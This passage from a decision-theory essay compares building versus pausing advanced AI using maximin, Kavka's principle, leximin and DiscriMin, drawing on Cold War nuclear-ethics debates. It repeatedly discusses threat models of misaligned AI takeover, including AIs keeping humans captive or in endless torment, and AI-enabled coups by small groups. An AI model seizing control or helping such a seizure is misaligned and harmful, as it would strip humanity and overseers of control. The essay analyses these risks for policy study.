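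He also answers people who would rather die than live under tyranny. They could still choose death under a tyranny, but a nuclear war would kill everyone who wanted to live. So even someone who values liberty above all has a reason to consider war worse.

This is a strong argument about the Soviet Union, but it doesn't apply to the worst futures considered here. A vindictive ruler with advanced AI, or a misaligned AI with the goal of preserving people, might prevent them from killing themselves. If nobody can choose death, a tyranny could be worse than extinction for most of the people living under it.

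### Avoiding disaster without ranking disasters

The philosopher Gregory Kavka agreed that nuclear war was the greater disaster, but he didn't think this settled what a superpower should do. In 1980, he wrote that a superpower would run a small risk of nuclear war if it kept its nuclear deterrent, and a larger risk of domination by its rival if it gave the deterrent up. He thought neither maximin nor expected utility could plausibly be applied here, and proposed that someone who faces a possible disaster whichever option they choose should minimize the chance of any disaster.

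Suppose that deterrence carries a 2% risk of nuclear war, that disarmament carries a 10% risk of domination, and that there are no other risks. Maximin favors disarmament, because domination is less bad than war. Kavka's principle favors deterrence, because 2% is less than 10%. Expected utility favors disarmament only if war is more than five times as bad as domination:

$$0.02 \times \text{harm of war} > 0.10 \times \text{harm of domination}.$$

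Kavka doubted that anyone could estimate such numbers reliably. His principle requires only knowing which option is more likely to end in disaster, but it makes sense only if the disasters are roughly comparable. If a war could end humanity and the domination would last 20 years, it could well be reasonable to accept a slightly higher total risk of disaster to avoid the war.

McMahan ranked war and domination in the same order as Kavka but came to the opposite conclusion about policy. He thought giving up nuclear weapons would be better than continuing deterrence as the United States then practiced it. He expected disarmament to reduce the risk of war at least about as much as it increased the risk of domination. He also thought that the worse war is compared with domination, the more added risk of domination people should accept to prevent war.

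People could also use Kavka's principle to choose between building and pausing when both might cause extinction. They would compare the total chance of disaster under each option, without having to decide whether a dictatorship is worse than a pandemic. Leximin requires such a ranking of outcomes but not their probabilities.

### Rankings in the debate about AI

Few people in the AI debate rank all the outcomes, but several have compared two of them. Matthew Barnett, who warned that an indefinite pause could lead to a global police state, grants that a clearly imminent AI catastrophe would be worse. The investor Peter Thiel considers a totalitarian one-world state a greater danger than the disasters it might promise to prevent, including those from AI. His main concern is that frightened people will accept such a state, which is a reason to think it likely, not worse than extinction.

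People who support a pause generally rank loss of control to AI as the worst outcome. Roussel and colleagues built this ranking into their model of two states, in which losing control of AI is always worse for a state than losing the race to a rival. They argue that this is because losing control would harm the whole world and be irreversible. But a rival's victory could also be global and irreversible if the winner used AI to rule forever. Their ranking is easy to defend if losing control means extinction, but harder to defend if people survive in comfort.

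Others compare possible rulers rather than policies. Tom Davidson tentatively considers human takeover worse than AI takeover, for the reasons discussed earlier, while many of his critics think AI takeover would be worse.

McMahan noticed that people's views on nuclear weapons followed "the ordering of their fears". Those who feared war described its horrors and played down the Soviet threat, while those who feared the Soviets said a war would be survivable. Something similar may happen with AI, since people who already favor building or pausing have a reason to describe the dangers of that option as mild. Their rankings are therefore weak evidence unless they give arguments for them.

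### Values, facts and different versions of an outcome

Some of these disagreements are about values and could remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose Jaspers and McMahan both knew that a world dictatorship would last forever, and that its subjects would be well fed and safe but never free. Jaspers might still think that preventing it was worth risking everyone's death, and McMahan might still think that most of those lives would be worth living.

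Russell and Hook also disagreed about the facts, in particular how long communist rule would last. Russell expected it to soften, but Hook thought resistance would be hopeless if communists ruled the world. People who resisted Hitler had been helped by the existence of countries that were still free or at war with him. A communist government, he argued, would run its own fake underground to catch opponents. And if it alone had nuclear weapons, it could threaten to destroy any community that refused to hand over its rebels.

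The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without ever ruling the world, so its collapse doesn't test Hook's prediction or prove Russell right. People still disagree about the same question. Bryan Caplan guesses that the risk of a perpetual world dictatorship is 5%, while 80,000 Hours considers it much lower. Better evidence about surveillance, succession and the loyalty of AI systems could narrow that disagreement.

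People can also seem to disagree because they have different versions of an outcome in mind. Barnett considers an AI catastrophe worse than a police state, and Thiel appears to think the opposite. But Barnett means a catastrophe that is clearly about to happen, while Thiel is worried about a totalitarian state that nobody could escape. Both might agree that extinction is worse than 20 years of repression, and that comfortable life under AI is better than permanent tyranny. To apply leximin, they would have to compare the worst realistic version of each outcome, which neither has done.

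## Which option has the worse second-worst outcome

Five outcomes that leave survivors could be the second-worst, after extinction. Building could lead to an AI takeover or to lasting rule by a small group using AI. Pausing could lead to authoritarian enforcement, to stagnation, or to a war or pandemic that advanced AI might have prevented. Suppose for now that each outcome can follow only from the option it is listed under. Under leximin, which breaks the tie on extinction by comparing the next-worst outcomes, the worse option is then the one that could lead to the worst of these five.

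### Counting the possible rankings

Someone with no idea how to rank the five outcomes could count the possible orders. There are 120 without ties, and each outcome ranks last in 24 of them. Three of the outcomes belong to pausing, so building comes out better in 72 orders and pausing in 48.

Small changes to the list can remove this apparent mild support for building. Stagnation can hardly be the worst of the five outcomes, since the same ban under a repressive regime would be worse. Removing the 24 orders that rank stagnation worst leaves 96, which split 48 to 48. But someone with the same belief could instead keep only the 60 orders in which enforcement is worse than stagnation. None of those rank stagnation worst either, yet building wins 36 of them and pausing 24.

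Merging or splitting outcomes also changes the result. Bales treats a seizure of power by people with AI as one form that human disempowerment could take. If we follow him and merge the two building candidates, there are four outcomes and 24 orders, and building wins 18. If we instead split AI takeover into the four futures described earlier (comfort, half of humanity dead, a thousand people in a space station, and endless agony), building has five entries to pausing's three and wins only three-eighths of the orders. In general, with $b$ entries for building and $p$ for pausing, building wins in a fraction

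$$\frac{p}{b+p}$$

of the orders. An option therefore does worse in the count simply because people have described its failures in more detail.

Counting the orders this way assumes that they are all equally likely, much as the principle of insufficient reason gives every state of the world the same weight. Maskin notes that people can describe nature in many ways, and they can describe catastrophes in many ways too. The count violates his condition that splitting a state shouldn't change the choice, because splitting one catastrophe into two can change which option the count favors. The orders also aren't equally plausible, since hardly anyone would consider slow economic growth worse than torture. So the counts are no evidence for either option, and only arguments about which outcomes belong at the bottom of the ranking can help.

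### AI dictatorship or an enforcement regime

Building and pausing could each lead to tyranny by removing a different obstacle to it. Bryan Caplan concluded at Econlib in 2005 that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession" and the great political danger is "movement in the direction of world government". Advanced AI could solve the succession problem, while a global pause might bring the world closer to a single government.

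The best argument for ranking AI dictatorship lower is that a ruler with advanced AI could do anything to people that an enforcement regime could, and more. An enforcement regime that still depends on human soldiers, officials and farmers can't kill most of them without destroying itself.

Human-staffed regimes can still be brutal. According to 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*, the Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. A world regime that killed the same share would kill about 2 billion people, without needing advanced AI. But 80,000 Hours finds that no oppressive regime has lasted unchanged for much more than a century, and that most, and possibly all, plausible routes to permanent totalitarianism use advanced AI.

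Suppose, for illustration, that a regime with human staff has a 1% chance of falling each year. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about one in 23,000. If AI cut the yearly risk to 0.01%, the chance would be about 90%. For anyone who cares about permanence or the long-run future, AI dictatorship is therefore much the more serious danger.

The first argument for ranking the enforcement regime as worse is its reach. An AI-enabled coup might capture only one country, but a regime that grew out of a global ban could cover the world from the start and would not need AI to keep control. According to a post at The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, a global totalitarian regime could last longer and be more oppressive than any in history because it would have no rivals.

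An enforcement regime would also have a lasting reason to be harsh, because it would have to search for hidden computers for as long as the ban lasted and might suspect anyone with technical skills. It would lack the secure power and abundance that might make a ruler less cruel, according to the Forethought essay on human takeover. So someone who cares most about how well survivors live, and who compares typical versions of the two regimes, could reasonably prefer to live under the AI dictator.

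But leximin compares the worst versions. An AI dictatorship could also be worldwide, and a ruler who wanted people to suffer could keep them suffering without relying on guards who might quit. By every standard, the worst AI dictatorship is at least as bad as the worst enforcement regime. The main objection is that perhaps no one could make such powerful AI obey, but in that case building it would probably lead to an AI takeover.

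### AI takeover or a war or pandemic

The best reason to rank an AI takeover as worse than even a terrible war is that its effects could be permanent. Survivors of a war would still control what happened next. They might rebuild badly or fight again, but nothing more powerful would stop them from rebuilding well. People who survived a takeover would depend on the AIs' goals indefinitely. The quality of survivors' lives could be a further reason, since hunger and radiation sickness end, whereas a misaligned AI with a distorted interest in people might keep them in a terrible condition.

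The best reason for the opposite order is the number of deaths. An AI with some motive to keep people alive could probably save nearly everyone as easily as a few, but nothing comparable limits the deaths from a virus or a ruined harvest. So someone who counts deaths and thinks an AI would spare either nobody or almost everybody should rank a war that kills most of humanity as worse than a takeover with survivors. This position is coherent, but it neglects the fighting during a takeover and the possibility that an AI would want only a few people as specimens.

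Without that assumption about AI motives, building and pausing tie on the number of deaths in their second-worst outcomes. A takeover could leave a handful of people alive, and so could a pandemic. If deaths are all that matter, and either option could lead to any number of deaths from zero to 8 billion, then both options have the same list of outcomes, and they tie under leximin at the second-worst outcome and every later one.

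For a total utilitarian, a permanent collapse and permanent AI rule would both lose nearly all the value of the future, so which is worse depends on the little value that remains. If the AIs had lives worth living, the collapse would probably be worse, since it would leave only a small, poor population on one planet. AI rule would be worse if the AIs felt nothing and the only humans they kept were a few unhappy captives.

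The next table puts the worst version of each option's candidates side by side, still assuming that the two options have no bad outcomes in common except extinction:

| Standard | Lowest candidate for building | Lowest candidate for pausing | Leximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among people now alive | A takeover or dictatorship that leaves a handful of people | A war or pandemic that leaves a handful of people | Neither |
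| Survivors' lives | Endless torture under a ruler with AI | Persecution by human guards | Pausing |
| Long-run value lost | Endless torture of a large population | Permanent collapse | Pausing |

If endless torture is worse than extinction, it is building's worst outcome, so pausing wins without a tie-break. If we leave out endless torture as unrealistic, the last two rows become much closer. A total utilitarian who expected the AIs to have good lives might then favor building, because the collapse would be the worst remaining candidate.

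### Outcomes that both options share

Building and pausing can lead to the same disasters. If a country cheats on a pause, its secret project can produce a misaligned AI. Bostrom also warns that a pause might exempt national security work. Military AI would then continue with less public oversight, which would make it easier for a small group to seize power. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose argues that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps in capability, because they leave people little time to study a system and correct it. If she is right, a pause that ended with a sudden jump could make an AI takeover more likely.

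A world that keeps building could also suffer the disasters listed under pausing. Bostrom thinks that AI just short of human level might spread the ability to make bioweapons, enable huge swarms of drones, or raise the stakes between countries enough to start a major war. If death rates change dramatically around that time, he expects them to rise rather than fall. Repression can also happen without a pause. 80,000 Hours cites a classification by the research institute V-Dem in which about half the world's countries are autocracies.

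We can rank the outcomes from worst to best by scoring extinction 0, an AI takeover with survivors 1, a police state 2, a pandemic 3 and a good future 9. Only the order of the scores matters, and someone else might rank the police state as worse than the takeover.

| Assumption | Building | Pausing | Leximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pause always holds | {0, 1, 3, 9} | {0, 2, 3, 9} | Pausing, at the second place |
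| The pause can fail and end in a takeover | {0, 1, 3, 9} | {0, 1, 2, 3, 9} | Building, at the third place |
| A world that builds can also become a police state | {0, 1, 2, 3, 9} | {0, 1, 2, 3, 9} | Neither |

In the second row, both options could end in extinction or in a takeover, so those outcomes don't favor either option. The third-worst outcome is a pandemic for building and a police state for pausing, and on that comparison building is the better option.

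A quick way to compare the options is to strike out every outcome that appears on both lists and find the worst one left. The option with that outcome loses, as long as the other option could lead to something better. This works because everything worse than that outcome is on both lists, so the lists, ordered from worst to best, are identical up to that point.

The deciding outcome can therefore be mild. Suppose that both options could lead to AI takeover, AI dictatorship, a police state and a pandemic, but only pausing could lead to stagnation in a free society. Leximin then favors building, because pausing might leave people living roughly as they do now. The worse outcomes don't affect the choice, even if a pause would make them all much less likely. If AI progress might also stall without a pause, then both options could lead to stagnation, and leximin favors neither.

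This is a particular problem for a pause with a fixed end date, because developers resume building when it ends and every outcome of building is still possible, only later. Pausing's possible outcomes therefore include all of building's, plus any that the pause adds. If the pause adds a new bad outcome, building ranks higher, and if it adds nothing, the two options tie. For pausing to rank higher, it would have to make some bad outcome of building impossible, not just less likely, or make possible a future better than any that building could produce.

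Solving alignment during the pause might rule out a misaligned takeover, but it would not rule out AI dictatorship. Removing that danger would take lasting changes to how countries control their armies and AI companies. A pause might give countries time to make those changes, but nobody could guarantee that they would.

### Canceling by state instead of by outcome

Removing a takeover from both lists may seem unfair to pausing. If AI can't be made safe, building it might lead to a takeover, whereas pausing leads to one only if somebody cheats. Even then, people are no worse off than if they had chosen to build.

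A related rule called DiscriMin takes this into account. Fortemps and Pirlot (2004), in *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin*, explain that it ignores every point on which two options do equally well and compares the worst results among the rest. They trace it partly to Barberà and Jackson (1988), in *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion*. If the points of comparison are states of the world, and $D$ is the set of states in which building and pausing have different results, pausing is better when

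$$\min_{s \in D} w(\text{pausing}, s) > \min_{s \in D} w(\text{building}, s).$$

Take three states, with a takeover scored 1, ordinary life without advanced AI scored 5, and a good future with AI scored 9:

| | AI can't be made safe, nobody cheats | AI can't be made safe, somebody cheats | AI can be made safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Pausing | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The set form of leximin lists each outcome once, so it compares {1, 9} for building with {1, 5} for pausing. Both sets include a takeover, valued at 1, so building wins because 9 is greater than 5. DiscriMin drops only the middle state, where both options have the same result. In the other two states, the worst result is 1 for building and 5 for pausing, so pausing wins.

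Fortemps and Pirlot prove that DiscriMin is equivalent to a rule called "no reason for regret". Here, people who paused might discover that AI could have been made safe and wish they had built it. But they would still be better off than if they had built AI that couldn't be made safe.

DiscriMin also avoids a problem with the state form of leximin, whose ranking can change when someone splits a state in two. DiscriMin uses only the worst result among the states where the options differ, so extra copies of a state make no difference. It can rate A equal to B and B equal to C while rating A above C, but this technical flaw can't cause trouble when there are only two options.

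DiscriMin often produces a tie at extinction. Suppose that in one state misaligned AI kills everyone if we build but not if we pause, and that in another a pandemic kills everyone unless advanced AI stops it. Each option then leads to extinction in a state where the other doesn't, so the worst differing result is 0 for both. DiscriMin compares only these worst differing results, so the second-worst outcomes can't break the tie. It favors pausing only for someone who denies that advanced AI could prevent extinction from some other disaster, and it favors building only for someone who denies that building could cause an extinction that pausing would avoid.

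### Anything conceivable, or only what has a credible mechanism

All these results depend on which outcomes count as possible. An analyst could count anything conceivable, or only outcomes for which someone can describe a credible mechanism, meaning a series of steps by which known causes could lead from the choice to the outcome.

The case for counting everything starts from how easily people dismiss remote dangers. The philosopher Michael Huemer, in Huemer (2020), imagines a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction and says that people would laugh at anyone who worried about it. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and an average life of 80 years, the expected loss is

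$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{8\ \text{billion} \times 1{,}000{,}000}{80} = 100\ \text{million lives}.$$

This is a good argument against ignoring small risks, but a poor one for counting them under leximin. Huemer multiplies the loss by its probability, so the same loss would matter a thousand times less if it were a thousand times less likely, whereas leximin would count it in full either way.

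A better argument is that people often learn of a mechanism late. Countries had nuclear weapons for almost four decades before scientists described nuclear winter. Someone in 1960 who counted only known mechanisms would have missed the worst effect of a nuclear war.

In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan went through a book's list of "conceivable horrors", which included asteroids, supervolcanoes, nanotechnology and AI, and wrote that only nuclear war gave him pause. A list of the worst outcomes of building advanced AI based on his judgment would have left out AI takeover. Many AI researchers now take that risk seriously, so a list made today could also omit something important.

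Leximin stops being useful if every conceivable outcome counts. A secret AI project could conceivably survive any ban and torture people forever. A world that kept building could conceivably stagnate, or fall under a police state that had nothing to do with AI. With enough imagination, every outcome belongs on both lists, so the two options tie at every rank from the worst outcome up. This doesn't prove that a stricter threshold for which outcomes count is correct, but anyone who wants leximin to settle the choice needs one.

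A minimum probability has the same weakness as counting rankings, even if it seems simpler than a test of mechanisms. Caplan thought no sensible person loses sleep over a one-in-a-million lifetime risk, although he calculated that removing such a risk for 7 billion people would be worth $70 billion at $10 million per life. But with a cutoff at one in a million, someone could remove nearly any outcome by describing its versions separately. If a thousand different viruses could each cause a catastrophe with a probability of one in two million, each would fall below the cutoff, even though the chance of a catastrophe from at least one of them would be about one in 2,000.

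Asking for a mechanism avoids this, because the viruses all work in much the same way. This test keeps some very unlikely outcomes, such as a large asteroid impact, and drops others that nobody can explain. It still requires judgment about how detailed the explanation must be, and the standard has to be the same for both options. Someone who counts a permanent police state as an outcome of pausing, without explaining how human guards would stay loyal forever, can't exclude a torturing AI as an outcome of building on the grounds that its motives are unclear.

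By this test, wars and pandemics belong on both lists. Rule by a small group with AI belongs on the list for building, because the steps of an AI-enabled coup are fairly clear. A misaligned AI takeover that people survive is more disputed because it depends on empirical claims that Bales wants its proponents to defend, but the possible motives for sparing people are specific enough to examine. A police state without advanced AI could credibly last for decades, but a million years is much less credible because it would take about 40,000 generations of guards.

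The possible outcomes of pausing depend on the kind of pause. If a ban could keep advanced AI from ever being built, it would rule out both AI dictatorship and AI takeover, and pausing would be the better option for anyone who ranks AI dictatorship at the bottom. But a permanent ban also needs a credible mechanism, and nobody has described one. If hidden projects or a change of government could plausibly end the ban, both outcomes are possible again, and the choice depends on the bad outcomes the ban adds.

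If the pause instead lasted until researchers had solved alignment, rule by a small group would still be possible under both options, so it wouldn't affect the comparison. If enforcement could also keep secret projects from succeeding, a misaligned takeover would be possible only under building. The leximin ranking would then depend on whether that takeover is worse than the police state the pause might require. The takeover is worse if judged by permanence, but if judged by the quality of survivors' lives, the answer depends on whether it is credible that a misaligned AI would mistreat people, because comfortable captivity under AI could easily be better than decades of persecution.
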